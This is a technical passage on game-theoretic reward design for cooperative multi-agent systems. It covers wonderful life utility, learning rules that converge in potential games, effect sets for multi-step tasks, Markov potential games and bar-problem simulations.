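| Equal split | 56.8% | 74.4% |
| Rule designed for the worst case | 68.8% | 80.2% |

The guarantee for wonderful life utility depends on how much less the second vehicle adds to a target than the first. If the first adds 1, the second adds 0.2, so the drop is 0.8 and the guarantee is 1/(1 + 0.8), or 55.6%. For every threshold up to 95% of the best value, the optimised rule was also less likely than the others to produce an equilibrium below it. Paccagnan and Marden judged each problem by its worst equilibrium, which puts wonderful life utility at a disadvantage because its strength is that the best joint action is always stable.

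A price of anarchy also doesn't cover the period before the agents reach an equilibrium, which can be very long. In *Optimal Design of Best Response Dynamics in Resource Allocation Games*, Konda, Chandan and colleagues (2022) therefore studied what happens when the agents start out absent and each chooses once, in turn. If they all maximise G, this is the greedy algorithm, which guarantees at least 1/(1 + c) of the best value for curvature c. Agents with wonderful life utility make the same choices, so they reach at least half of the best value after one round, and G can only rise as they later improve their own utilities.

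The best rule for a single round guarantees 1 − c/2, which is also one half for coverage. Konda and colleagues add that rules designed for the best long-run guarantee can perform arbitrarily badly in the short run.

This can happen under Gairing's rule. Suppose ten agents choose in turn and site A is worth 1. Agent 1 can choose only A, and each later agent can choose A or a private site worth slightly less than the share of A it would get at that moment. All ten go to A, so G is 1 after the first round. In the second round, four agents leave A because their shares have shrunk, which raises G to about 82% of its best value. With wonderful life utility, agents 2 to 10 would have gone to their private sites at once, giving G its best value of about 2.4.

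### Agents that belong to different owners

A designer cannot set the goals of agents that belong to different companies. Each owner i has its own value v_i(a) for the joint action, G is the sum of these values, and the designer can influence the owners only through payments. Suppose owner i receives

t_i(a) = Σ_{j≠i} v_j(a) − G(c_i, a_-i),

where a negative amount is a charge. Adding its own value v_i(a) gives G(a) − G(c_i, a_-i), so the owner has the same incentives as an agent with wonderful life utility. If c_i is absence, and absence is worth nothing to the owner, the payment equals the change it causes in the other owners' values while their actions stay fixed.

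Road tolls work this way. In Garrido-Merchán's example, one road always costs a driver 1, and the other costs x, the fraction of drivers who use it. Without a toll, everyone takes the second road, and the average cost is 1. A toll of x on the second road charges each driver for the delay it causes the others. Half the drivers then take each road, and the average cost, not counting the toll, falls to its minimum of 0.75.

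The designer can calculate such payments only if it knows the owners' values, and the owners may lie if asked for them. In the earlier auction, removing a bidder while everyone else keeps the same items doesn't change what the others have, so nobody would pay anything if payments were based on wonderful life utility. The third bidder, who values the pair of items at 9, could bid 20, win both for free and gain 9.

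The Clarke payment, used in Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auctions, prevents this by letting the others reorganise. Without the third bidder, the other two would get 11, so the third would have to pay 11 for items it values at 9, and it does better by bidding honestly. The honest outcome is not budget balanced either, since the first two bidders pay 4 and 3 and the auctioneer keeps the 7.

For artificial agents, the Clarke version has no such benefit. It would reward agent i with G(a) minus the most that the others could achieve without agent i. This maximum is a constant, because it doesn't depend on what the others actually do. For each drone the constant is 10, so the rewards are 4 when the drones split up, 0 when both are at A and −6 when both are at B. Subtracting a constant removes no noise, so each drone's reward would be as noisy as the team reward.

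## Which learning rules are proved to reach an equilibrium

A good equilibrium helps the designer only if the agents find it. If agents take turns improving their rewards, a potential function guarantees that they will reach an equilibrium. But often nobody can assign the turns, and agents may have to guess what the others will do. Shamma (2009), in *Game Theoretic Learning for Distributed Autonomous Systems*, sorts learning rules for such teams by what an agent can observe: the action of every other agent, a summary such as the number of vehicles on each road, or only its own reward.

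### Better replies with inertia

One way to avoid having agents take turns is to have them change actions only some of the time. In each round, an agent that could raise its reward by changing its action does so with a fixed probability and otherwise repeats its last action. Game theorists call this tendency to repeat an action inertia. The agent needs to know what each of its actions would earn against the others' current actions, but it needs no memory.

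Suppose both drones are at A. Without inertia, both would move every round and never reach an optimum. If each instead moves with probability 1/2, there is a 1/2 chance that exactly one moves, which takes the team to an optimum. Otherwise both drones are still in the same place, and the odds are the same in the next round. They therefore need two rounds on average, and the chance that they are still searching after ten is 1 in 1,024.

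The general proof uses the fact that a chain of single-agent improvements leads from any joint action to a pure equilibrium. Inertia gives each step of the chain a positive chance of happening, with one agent moving and the rest repeating their actions. So for some number of rounds K and some probability p > 0, the team reaches an equilibrium within K rounds with probability at least p, wherever it starts. The chance of not reaching one within mK rounds is then at most (1 − p)^m, which shrinks to zero as m grows. The argument requires only an ordinal potential and finitely many agents and actions. Its bound on the time to reach equilibrium can be very loose, because p can be tiny in a large team.

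Better reply behaves identically under wonderful life utility and the team reward, because h_i cancels when an agent compares two of its own actions. The same is true of fictitious play and log-linear learning when agents can calculate their rewards exactly. The choice of reward then affects only how much an agent must know to calculate it.

### Fictitious play

In fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, each agent counts how often every other agent has taken each action. It treats these frequencies as fixed, independent probabilities and picks the action with the highest expected reward. It must therefore see everyone's actions and know its own reward function. Monderer and Shapley proved in 1996 that fictitious play converges to a Nash equilibrium in every potential game.

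However, the theorem concerns the frequencies, and the equilibrium may be one in which agents randomise. A drone that expects its teammate to be at A with probability q expects a wonderful life utility of 10(1 − q) at A and 4q at B, so it prefers A when q is below 5/7. Suppose both drones start at A and break ties in the same way. Each sees its teammate at A and goes to B, which lowers q to 1/2 and sends both back to A, and they keep moving together. The frequency of A converges to 5/7, which would be an equilibrium if the drones randomised independently. But they are always at the same site, so G averages 8.3, less than if both had stayed at A.

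Fictitious play also takes a lot of computation in large teams. With 20 agents and two actions each, an agent has to average its reward over 524,288 combinations of the others' actions. Shamma describes a version that takes less computation, called joint strategy fictitious play. For each of its own actions, the agent keeps a running average of what that action would have earned in past rounds, given what the others actually did. A driver choosing among roads can calculate these averages from traffic reports, without identifying the other drivers. Marden, Arslan and Shamma proved in 2005 that this version, with inertia added, converges to an equilibrium in potential games.

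Giving every past round equal weight makes agents slow to adapt. If a drone has seen its teammate at A for 1,000 rounds and the teammate then moves to B for good, the drone needs 401 more rounds before it prefers A. If it instead gives the latest round a weight of 10% and gradually reduces the weight of older rounds, it needs four.

Smyrnakis and Veres address the same weakness with an extended Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a hidden quantity that changes over time. Each agent assumes that every other agent has a hidden propensity for each action and that these propensities drift at random. It predicts the propensities, chooses its best response, observes what the others do and corrects its estimates. Smyrnakis had earlier proved convergence when each agent has two actions, both for potential games and for two-agent games with a pure equilibrium. Smyrnakis and Veres extend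 the result to every game in which a chain of improving moves leads from any joint action to an equilibrium, a class that includes all finite potential games.

The proof requires that agents don't keep switching at the same moment forever. Small random numbers in the filter's settings break the symmetry, but the supporting proposition establishes this only "with high probability", so the guarantee is weaker than the theorem's wording suggests. In a simulation, two robots carrying a heavy object had to choose the same way around each corner. They completed all 100 runs with the Kalman filter, but only 34% with particle filters, which need more computation. Agreeing on a turn took 23 to 30 rounds on average.

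### Agents that see only their own rewards

All these rules require an agent to know what its other actions would have earned. Shamma also presents a rule, developed with Marden, Young and Arslan, for agents that can measure only the reward they receive. Each agent keeps a baseline action and the reward it last earned from that action. It usually repeats the baseline action, but with a small probability ε it tries a random one and adopts it if the reward is higher. In a potential game, the designer can bring the long-run probability that the agents are at an equilibrium as close to 1 as desired by making ε small enough.

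With this rule, the choice between wonderful life utility and the team reward does affect learning, because the agent compares rewards from different rounds. Suppose each of the 200 drones in the fleet of 100 pairs experiments in 1% of rounds. When one drone experiments, there is an 86% chance that at least one of the other 199 is experimenting too. Under the team reward, the drone cannot separate their effects on G from its own. Under wonderful life utility with absence as the reference, only its partner can interfere, and the chance of that is 1%.

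### Log-linear learning

The rules so far can stop at a poor equilibrium. Maddux, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Finite-time convergence to an ε-efficient Nash equilibrium in potential games*, name log-linear learning as the only rule known to converge to the equilibrium with the highest potential. At each step, one agent chosen at random reconsiders its action while the others repeat theirs. It picks action a_i with probability

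exp(u_i(a_i, a_-i)/T) / Σ_b exp(u_i(b, a_-i)/T),

where the sum runs over all of its actions b and T is the temperature. At a low temperature the agent nearly always picks its best response. It needs to know what each of its actions would earn against the others' current actions.

Lawrence Blume showed in 1993 that the long-run share of time at each joint action has a simple form in an exact potential game. Under wonderful life utility it is

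μ(a) = exp(G(a)/T) / Z,

where Z is the sum of exp(G/T) over all joint actions. To check this, take two joint actions a and a' that differ only in agent i's action. The agent's reward is G + h_i, and exp(h_i/T) appears in both the numerator and the denominator of its choice probability, so it cancels. With n agents, the probability of going from a to a' in one step is therefore

P(a → a') = (1/n) exp(G(a')/T) / S,

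where S is the sum of exp(G(b, a_-i)/T) over agent i's actions b. Multiplying by the share of time at a gives

μ(a) P(a → a') = exp(G(a)/T) exp(G(a')/T) / (n Z S).

Swapping a and a' leaves the right-hand side unchanged, since S depends only on the other agents. Equal probability therefore flows in each direction between a and a', so μ stays constant over time. The agents can get from any joint action to any other by changing one at a time, so the distribution of their joint action approaches μ wherever they start.

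For the two drones at T = 1, the weights are:

| Joint action | G | exp(G) | Share of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One drone at each site (two joint actions) | 14 | 1,202,604 each | 99.1% in total |
| Both at A | 10 | 22,026 | 0.9% |
| Both at B | 4 | 55 | 0.002% |

This result holds only if G itself is the potential. The equal split has a different potential, which is 15 at (A, A) and 14 when the drones separate. With the same learning rule, the drones then spend 58% of the time at (A, A), and that share rises towards 100% as the temperature falls. The agents also have to update one at a time. If both drones updated in every step at T = 1, they would be apart only about half the time.

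A larger team needs a lower temperature. In the fleet of 100 pairs at T = 1, each pair is at an optimum 99.1% of the time, but all 100 are at an optimum simultaneously only 40% of the time. Raising the 40% to 99% requires lowering the temperature to about 0.47.

Arslan, Marden and Shamma found in 2007 that the long-run distribution stays the same even if an agent compares its current action with just one random alternative. Shamma adds a version for robots that can reach only nearby positions, and this version still favours the joint actions with the highest potential.

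### The price of a low temperature

Lowering the temperature makes the best equilibrium more likely in the long run, but it also makes a worse one harder to leave. Suppose that G is 10 if two agents both act, 9 if neither acts and 0 if only one does. To get from 9 to 10, one agent must first act alone, which lowers G to 0. The table shows the long-run share of time the agents spend at the best joint action and the average number of updates they need to reach it from neither acting.

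| Temperature | Time at the best joint action | Updates needed to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62% | 184 |
| 1 | 73% | 16,200 |
| 0.5 | 88% | 131 million |
| 0.2 | 99.3% | 7 × 10^19 |

At a million updates per second, the last row would take about two million years. Starting at a high temperature and lowering it gradually can help, but it still has to fall slowly enough for the agents to escape.

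Maddux and colleagues proved the first bound on this time that covers all potential games. It assumes that the potential is scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and that each agent has at least four actions. Their bound on the number of steps grows as e^(4/T), where T is the temperature. At a temperature low enough for the required accuracy, the bound is exponential in the number of agents. They argue that some such growth is unavoidable without further assumptions, because finding a nearly optimal joint action is computationally hard in general. If the agents are interchangeable, the bound grows only polynomially with their number.

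The bound is too large to be useful as a forecast. If five agents have four actions each, and the best joint action has a G at least 0.1 higher than any other, the formula gives more than 10^188 steps to guarantee an expected G within 0.1 of the best. The team could try all 1,024 joint actions one by one. The true time may be far shorter than the bound, but Maddux and colleagues have no matching lower bound and leave open whether it is.

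### Continuous actions

Many engineering choices, such as a radio's transmission power, vary on a continuous scale. *Game-theoretical control with continuous action sets* (Perkins, Mertikopoulos and Leslie, 2014), motivated by wonderful life utility, develops a learning rule for this case. Each agent maintains a critic, which estimates what every action would earn given how the others currently behave, and an actor, which is the probability distribution from which the agent draws its actions. After each round, the agent adjusts the critic towards the rewards its actions would have earned. It then draws an action with probability weighted by exp(estimated reward/η), where η is a noise level, and shifts the actor slightly towards that action. The actor's steps shrink faster than the critic's, so in the long run the critic keeps up with the others' behaviour.

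The theorem covers potential games in which every agent chooses from a bounded interval and a small change in any action changes the rewards only slightly. The sets of possible end points must also be separate. Under these conditions, the agents' distributions converge with probability 1 to logit equilibria, where every agent randomises with the weights just described, given the others' distributions. The proof shows that the expected potential plus η times the total entropy (randomness) of the agents' choices rises along the average path of learning until the distributions reach a logit equilibrium.

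Logit equilibria approximate Nash equilibria when η is small, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that agents reach the best one, whereas log-linear learning does select it. The agents don't need to observe one another, but each must know what every action available to it would have earned in each round. Perkins and colleagues consider this requirement relatively harmless in many settings. In congestion problems, for example, an agent can calculate these payoffs from the load on each facility.

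### How slow convergence can be

Fictitious play can be very slow even when the potential guarantees convergence. *(Doubly) Exponential Lower Bounds for Follow the Regularized Leader in Potential Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2026) gives examples with n agents, each with two actions, in which the number of rounds is doubly exponential in n. The agents in these games all receive the same reward, but the result also applies to wonderful life utility because h_i cancels.

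The construction is a long path through the joint actions. Each step changes one agent's action, and the path never passes next to an earlier part of itself, so there are no shortcuts. G is k at the k-th joint action on the path and 0 everywhere off it. At the k-th point, exactly one agent can improve G by changing its action, and only by 1. At the previous point, that new action would have earned 0, so its total payoff fell behind the current action's by k − 1 per round. It catches up by only 1 per round at the k-th point. The team therefore stays there at least about k − 1 times as long as at the previous point, and the waiting times grow like factorials.

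With five agents, the longest such path has 14 joint actions. Play stays at the 13th alone for at least 12! (about 479 million) rounds. Better reply with an inertia of 1/2 would complete the whole path in 26 rounds on average, because it doesn't depend on the history of play.

Softer versions of fictitious play have the same problem. In multiplicative weights, agents choose actions with probabilities that grow exponentially with the total reward each action would have earned so far. Anagnostides and colleagues show that two agents using such rules can need a number of rounds exponential in their number of actions, even to get near an equilibrium. However, with small enough steps the potential never falls, even if all agents update at once. Anagnostides and colleagues also prove that learners with a standard long-run performance guarantee reach an approximate equilibrium if they take turns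 and update only when the gain is at least ε. The bound on the number of rounds is exponential in 1/ε².

Gradient methods do better. With these methods, agents repeatedly shift their probabilities a little in the direction that raises their reward. According to *Convergence of Regret Matching in Potential Games and Constrained Optimization* (2025), they can find a Nash equilibrium in a potential game, although extremely precise solutions are probably hard to compute. *Learning Equilibria in Coordination Games via Minorization-Maximization* (2026) adds a smoothing term that gives its coordination games a single equilibrium. The error of gradient learning then shrinks exponentially, and the result is an approximate equilibrium of the original game.

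If a designer can only estimate wonderful life utility, the resulting game may have only an approximate potential. *Asymmetric Network Games* (2025) studies games in which a change in an agent's reward can differ from the change in the potential by up to α. If agents take turns and move only for gains above 2α, they still stop after finitely many steps, at a point where none could gain more than 2α. This is because each move raises the potential by more than α, and a bounded potential cannot keep rising by that much. If an agent's estimate of the subtracted term is off by at most δ, α is at most 2δ.

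### Learning without a potential

Jason Marden, Peyton Young and Lucy Pao published a learning rule in 2012 that does not need a potential. Their agents see only their own rewards, yet in the long run they spend nearly all their time at joint actions that maximise the sum of the rewards. The game only has to be interdependent, meaning that any group of agents can always affect the reward of somebody outside it. Games with generic payoffs, where no two rewards coincide, meet this condition. The joint actions that maximise the sum need not be equilibria. In a prisoner's dilemma, for example, the agents would mostly cooperate.

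Each agent remembers a baseline action and reward and is either content or discontent. A content agent nearly always repeats its baseline action. If its action or reward changes, it takes the new pair as its baseline. It then becomes content with probability ε^(1−u), where u is its reward on a scale from 0 to 1, or else becomes discontent and picks actions at random until it is content again. With ε = 0.01, an agent becomes content with probability 63% at a reward of 0.9 and 6% at 0.4. Agents therefore stay longest at joint actions with a high total reward.

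A designer could use this rule with any rewards that add up to G, including the equal split. Wonderful life utility would be the wrong choice because its rewards don't always add up to G. Suppose site A is worth 10 with one drone and 17 with two, and site B is worth 6 with one or two. The best joint action is (A, A), with a G of 17. Each drone's wonderful life utility there is 7, for a total of 14, but the total is 16 when the drones separate. The rule would therefore send them to separate sites.

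The rule's main drawback is that it is slow. The proof requires a content agent to experiment with probability ε^c, where c is at least the number of agents. With ε = 0.01, that is at most once in 10,000 rounds on average for two agents and once in 10^20 for ten. The theorem describes the limit as ε approaches zero and gives no useful bound on the time needed. Discontent agents also act at random, which may be unacceptable for aircraft or power grids. Random noise in a measured reward would look like a change and make an agent discontent when nothing had changed.

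Other rules have narrower guarantees when the game has no potential. Garrido-Merchán points to theorems showing that no rule converges to a Nash equilibrium in every game if each agent learns without knowing the others' rewards. *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* (2025) finds that agents making gradual, smoothed best responses converge to a randomised equilibrium if it meets a stability condition and they start close enough to it. Their error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds.

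## When actions have lasting effects

The proof that G is a potential covers only a single joint decision. In a task with many steps, an agent's action changes the situation that all the agents face next, and the others may respond. The term subtracted at a later step can then depend on the agent's earlier action, in which case it no longer cancels.

### How a worse plan can earn more

Suppose a warehouse robot acts in two steps. At the first step, it opens or closes a loading door, which earns the team nothing in itself. If the door is open, other robots bring in goods worth 10 at the second step, whatever the first robot does then. If the door is closed, no goods come in, and the first robot can work alone, which earns 3, or stand idle, which earns 0. The designer applies wonderful life utility separately at each step, with standing idle as the reference action.

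| Plan | G at step 2 | G at step 2 if the robot idled then | Robot's total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the door | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Close it, then work | 3 | 0 | 3 |

At the first step, G is 0 whatever the robot does, so the difference is 0 as well. Over the two steps the robot earns 3 by closing the door and nothing by opening it. It learns to close the door, and the team gets 3 instead of 10.

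To see what went wrong, let s_t be the state of the system at step t, and let G(s_t, a_t) be the global reward at that step. The agent's total reward is

Σ_t G(s_t, a_t) − Σ_t G(s_t, c_i, a_-i,t).

The designer wants to maximise the first sum. The second sum leaves out the agent's action at step t, but it still contains s_t, which the agent's earlier actions helped produce. When the robot opens the door, it raises the subtracted term from 0 to 10, so it gets no credit for opening it. A reference action that depends on the agent's own choice causes the same problem in a single decision.

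Li, Xie and Lu (2022), in *Difference Advantage Estimation for Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, warn that subtracting from the reward at every step, as the learning method Dr.Reinforce does, can lead agents away from the team's objective. They correct for this by adding back, at each step, the discounted amount that the next step will subtract. COMA instead subtracts from an estimate of all future reward.

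### The effect set

Wolpert and Tumer solved the problem by making the subtraction cover everything that the action changes. Their G rates a complete history of the system, ζ, which records the condition of every part j at every time t. The effect set of an agent's action at time 0 contains each entry (j, t) that would change, in at least one possible history, if the agent acted differently at time 0. It usually includes the agent's own later actions and the other agents' responses. The reward is

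u_i(ζ) = G(ζ) − G(ζ with a fixed value in place of every entry in the effect set).

Wolpert and Tumer proved that this reward is aligned with G. In the altered history, entries inside the effect set have fixed values, and entries outside it are by definition unaffected by the agent's action at time 0. The action therefore cannot change the value of G there, so the subtracted term cancels as it does in a single decision. The theorem covers deterministic systems, but a learning program can still make random choices, because they treat those choices as the output of a pseudo-random number generator.

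In the warehouse, the effect set of the robot's first action contains the door's position, the deliveries and the robot's second action. Suppose the fixed values are a closed door, no deliveries and an idle robot. The designer then subtracts 0 under either plan, so the robot receives 10 for opening the door and 3 for closing it and working. If the fixed values were worth 10 instead, the rewards would be 0 and −7, and opening the door would still rank higher.

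The proof also works for any larger set that contains the effect set, so a designer who is unsure should include too much rather than too little. However, a larger set adds more noise. Replacing the entire history subtracts only a constant, so the agent effectively receives the team reward. Wolpert and Tumer allow the designer to leave out entries that don't affect G and, usually, entries whose effects on G cancel one another.

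Effect sets can grow quickly. Suppose 200 drones form a ring, and each reacts to what its two neighbours did at the previous step. One drone's action affects 3 drones after one step, 21 after ten and all 200 after a hundred. If G is a sum over the steps, the subtraction removes less and less noise, and after a hundred steps it removes none.

### A history that need not be possible

As in a single decision, the substitution is fictional, so the altered history need not obey the system's dynamics. The warehouse's designer could set the door to closed and the deliveries to their full value, even though no goods can pass through a closed door. Wolpert and Tumer call this independence from the dynamics a "crucial strength" because nobody has to predict how a whole network of learning programs would have developed if one agent had acted differently.

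The more literal approach does require that prediction. It treats an agent's entire policy, meaning its rule for choosing an action in every situation, as a single action. Let V(π) be the expected total of G when the agents follow the policies π. Agent i then receives

u_i(π) = V(π) − V(c_i, π_-i),

where c_i is now a fixed reference policy. The one-shot proof applies unchanged, because the other agents' policies stay fixed even if the actions they produce do not. With "close the door, then idle" as the reference policy, the robot again earns 10 or 3. But someone has to simulate the whole task once more for each agent, with all the others responding to the reference policy.

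The fictional version avoids the simulation, but the designer still has to know enough about the dynamics to tell which entries belong in the effect set. Wolpert and Tumer suggest starting from a guess. In their packet-routing and bar simulations, they assumed that an agent's choice mainly affected that agent's own state, and this worked well. The designer also has to define G for histories that cannot occur, and if the guess is wrong, those values can mislead the agents.

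### Leaders and followers

Wolpert and Tumer designed a simulation in which a wrong guess would do as much damage as possible. They changed the bar problem so that each leader had two followers, who attended the same night as their leader regardless of what their own learning programs chose. Each week, a leader and its followers contributed an amount R_xyz to G, where x is the leader's night and y and z are the followers' nights. Because the followers always copy their leader, only amounts with three equal indices, such as R_000 and R_111, can occur. The designer still has to set the others because the subtraction may use them.

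Their small example has only two nights, 0 and 1, with R_000 = 0 and R_111 = 1, so every leader should choose night 1. A replaced agent's choice is fixed at night 0. If a leader's guessed effect set contains the leader and both its followers, the subtracted term is R_000. The leader then correctly earns 1 for choosing night 1 and 0 for choosing night 0.

Now suppose the guess contains the leader and another leader's followers. When the leader chooses night 1, the replacement moves it to night 0 but leaves its own followers at night 1. Its reward is R_111 − R_011, or 1 − R_011, while its reward for night 0 is still 0. If R_011 is 2, the leader earns −1 for the right choice and 0 for the wrong one. Replacing the other leader's followers adds the same amount to both rewards, so the wrong choice still earns more. The leader's behaviour thus depends on R_011, which the team can never receive.

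The full simulation had seven nights. For one set of runs, Wolpert and Tumer chose the amounts so that G would fall to its minimum if no leader's guessed effect set included its followers. They averaged the results over 50 runs. When the guesses were random, G began low and declined. It stayed close to the values of G in runs where every leader's guess left out its followers.

At week 500, Wolpert and Tumer switched on a program that re-estimated the effect sets. For each agent, it examined past attendance and selected the two agents whose choices correlated most strongly with that agent's. G rose abruptly to its optimum. They also ran the simulation with random amounts, again averaging over 50 runs, and re-estimated the sets at week 2,000. G dipped briefly before it reached the optimum. Without the re-estimation, G stopped changing after week 2,000.

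The conditions made this repair easy. Followers copied their leaders perfectly, so the correlations were as strong as possible, and the program selected two agents for each leader, which was exactly how many followers each had. Correlation also cannot show who influences whom, so the program would have put leaders into their followers' effect sets too. This was harmless only because the followers' choices had no effect. Every run used wonderful life utility, so the experiment doesn't show whether the team reward, which needs no effect sets, would have done as well.

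### Markov potential games

Researchers in reinforcement learning usually model tasks with lasting effects as Markov games. At each step, the agents observe the state and choose their actions simultaneously. Each agent receives a reward, and the next state depends on the current state and actions, possibly with some randomness. An agent's policy gives its action, or the probabilities of its actions, based only on the current state. Agent i's value V_i(s; π) is the expected sum of its discounted rewards from state s onwards when the agents follow the policies π. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is below 1.

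Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021), in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, define a Markov potential game as one with a function Φ such that

V_i(s; π'_i, π_-i) − V_i(s; π_i, π_-i) = Φ(s; π'_i, π_-i) − Φ(s; π_i, π_-i)

for every agent i, every state s and every change of policy by that agent alone. It follows that

V_i(s; π) = Φ(s; π) + U_i(s; π_-i)

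for some function U_i of the other agents' policies. This is the form G + h_i again, with policies in place of actions. The team reward always gives a Markov potential game, and so does the reward that compares an agent's policy with a fixed reference policy.

Every Markov potential game has a Nash equilibrium in which no agent randomises. Leonardos and colleagues also prove that policy gradient learning brings the agents close to an equilibrium, even if they all update at once and each uses only its own rewards. Let ε be the most any agent could still gain by changing its policy. The bound on the number of rounds grows as 1/ε² if the agents know their gradients exactly and as 1/ε⁶ if they estimate them from samples. Even for two agents with two states, two actions each, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the bound for exact gradients is more than a billion rounds with its remaining constants set to 1.

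*Gradient play in stochastic games* (2021) proves that the number of rounds grows only in proportion to the number of agents. Neither result guarantees that the agents reach the best equilibrium. In one of the paper's simulations, two agents with a shared reward repeatedly chose which of two networks to join. They always approached an equilibrium, but the game had 13 strict equilibria with different total rewards, and the agents' starting policies determined which one they reached.

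### When step-by-step rewards lose the potential

A Markov game can lack a potential even if the agents play a potential game in every state. Leonardos and colleagues give an example whose rewards are exactly those that step-by-step wonderful life utility would give in the following task.

Two drones survey one valley at a time together and earn the team a reward of 2 at every step. Only drone 1's camera works in the north valley, and only drone 2's works in the south. With absence as the reference, drone 1 earns 2 in the north and 0 in the south, and drone 2 earns the reverse. Each drone also sends a signal of 0 or 1 at every step. Both drones stay where they are if the signals match and fly to the other valley if they differ.

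Neither drone can change its immediate reward, so each valley on its own is trivially a potential game. The team reward is the same in both valleys, but drone 1 earns more in the north and drone 2 earns more in the south, so they play matching pennies with their signals. Suppose they are in the north and both plan to send 0. Drone 2 gains 2 at the next step by switching to 1, because they then fly south. Drone 1 then gains 2 by switching as well, since the signals match again and they stay. Drone 2 gains 2 by switching back, and then so does drone 1. The plans are now the same as at the start, but the gains add up to 8. If these rewards had a potential, the gains would add up to 0. Under the team reward, every pair of policies would be an equilibrium.

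*Gradient play in stochastic games* reaches the same conclusion using a prisoner's dilemma over many steps, where the rewards do not depend on the state. The reverse can also happen. In another example from Leonardos and colleagues, one agent's gain in one state is the other's loss, but a step later each receives what the other earned, adjusted for the discount. Their total rewards over the two steps are therefore equal, and the game as a whole has a potential.

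Step-by-step wonderful life utility keeps the potential if the agents' actions never affect the state. For instance, the weather may change the value of the sites from day to day, wherever the drones go. An agent then cannot influence the states in which the designer applies the reference action, so the subtracted terms depend only on the other agents' policies. Both 2021 papers prove that, under this condition, a potential game in every state is enough for the whole game to have a potential. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still lists this condition among the standard ones.

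*Gradient play in stochastic games* adds a condition that allows lasting effects. Each agent has a local state that depends only on its own past, and it chooses its actions by looking at that local state alone. In the paper's example, several users share a radio channel. User i transmits with power a_i, which drains its battery, s_i. The potential for one step is

G = log(1 + Σ_j h_j a_j) + α Σ_j s_j,

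where h_j is the strength of user j's connection and α is the value of stored charge. Each user receives

u_i = log(1 + h_i a_i / (1 + Σ_{j≠i} h_j a_j)) + α s_i.

This reward equals G minus the value G would have if user i's power and battery level were both zero. A user's actions affect only its own power and battery level, so the reward is wonderful life utility with the whole effect set replaced.

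If the designer replaced the power but not the battery level, the battery term would cancel and users would have no reason to save charge. Suppose there is a single user with h = 1 and α = 0.5, and one unit of power uses one unit of charge. Two more steps follow, and we ignore the discount. Transmitting one unit now raises G by log 2 (about 0.69) but lowers it by 0.5 at each of the two later steps. The user's reward would rise by 0.69 even though G falls by about 0.31 overall.

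### Research from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers have added special cases, but there still seems to be no general theorem on when wonderful life utility gives a Markov potential game. Garrido-Merchán's survey proves the result only for a single joint decision, then states that a Markov game has a potential if each agent's reward is a shared reward plus a term that depends on the state and that agent's own action. The two valleys example meets this condition, because the shared reward is zero and each drone's own term depends only on the state, but it has no potential.

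*Markov Population Potential Game* (2026), which models traffic as a large population of travellers, also warns that a potential at every stage is not enough by itself. It proves that this does suffice if a traveller's next state does not depend on how the population as a whole behaves.

Work on automated driving comes closer to wonderful life utility. *Markov Potential Game Construction and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and *Markov Potential Game and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) study vehicles whose rewards have a term for their own driving, such as keeping to a desired speed, and a term for each other vehicle, such as a collision penalty. Both prove that the game has a potential if the two vehicles in each pair always receive the same term for that pair and no vehicle's actions affect how another vehicle's state changes. The potential adds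 up every vehicle's own term and every pair's term, counting each once. If we take this potential as G, a vehicle's reward is exactly G minus the value G would have if that vehicle and its whole path were absent.

The reward no longer matches G if drivers react to one another. Suppose a car gains 2 by cutting in, and the car behind brakes in time but loses 3 from the delay. The cars don't collide, so the pair term stays at zero. The first car's reward rises by 2 while G falls by 1, because the reward omits the second car's braking, which is in the first car's effect set.

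## Simulations of one-shot problems

The proofs don't show how much faster a learning program improves when it receives wonderful life utility instead of the team reward. Researchers have mostly measured this on problems where the agents act, receive their rewards and then face the same problem again.

### The bar problem

The economist W. Brian Arthur introduced the bar problem in 1994. His agents decide each week whether to visit a bar that is enjoyable only when it isn't crowded. If most of them expect a quiet evening, most of them go and the bar is packed. In the version that Wolpert and colleagues studied in 1999, every agent goes once a week and chooses one of seven nights. The global reward for a week is

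G = Σ_k α_k x_k e^(−x_k/6),

where x_k is the number of agents that attend on night k and α_k is the weight of that night. A night is worth most when exactly six agents attend. There were 168 agents, four times as many as it takes to put six on every night, so most of them had to go where they would do the least harm. In one setting all seven nights had a weight of 1. In the other, one night had a weight of 7 and the rest counted for nothing.

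Each agent kept an estimate of its reward for each night and, after a visit, moved the estimate for that night towards the reward it had just received. It chose its next night at random, favouring nights with higher estimates, and its choices became less random over time. The table combines the convergence times, averaged over 50 runs, with the value of G in a typical run from *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*.

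| Reward | Weeks to converge, one night counts | Weeks to converge, all nights count | G at week 2,000, all nights count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wonderful life utility, with absence as the reference | About 250 | Under 220 | 13.05 |
| Team reward | 1,250 | 6,500 | 6.01 |
| Equal division of each night's value | Got worse | Got worse | 3.25 |

The figures for wonderful life utility were calculated from the reported ratios. The team reward took about 5 times as long as wonderful life utility when one night counted and over 30 times as long when all nights did. Both rewards eventually led to the best value of G.

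In the typical run with wonderful life utility, six agents attended on each of six nights and the other 132 all attended on the seventh, which kept the first six nights from overcrowding. An agent on the crowded night adds almost nothing to G, but it would lower G by about 0.03 if it became the seventh visitor on a quiet night, so it stays.

Under equal division, an agent's share of a night's reward shrinks with every extra visitor. When all nights count, each agent therefore prefers the emptiest night, and attendance evens out at 24 per night, which gives a G of only 3.1. When only one night counts, every agent prefers that night because the others give no reward. If all 168 agents attend it, G is practically zero. Better learning brings the agents closer to these bad equilibria, which explains why G fell as they gained experience.

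### Did the theory predict the speed?

Wolpert and Tumer calculated that wonderful life utility should be about 11 times as learnable as the team reward when all nights count and attendance is spread evenly. But their printed formula gives a ratio of about 23 for 168 agents.

We can also compare the noise directly, using the later definition of learnability. If all the agents choose at random, the standard deviation of an agent's reward is about 0.24 under the team reward and about 0.027 under wonderful life utility. The signal is the same under both rewards, so wonderful life utility is about 9 times as learnable. The signal is small, since G rises by only 0.006 when one agent moves between two nights that each have 24 visitors.

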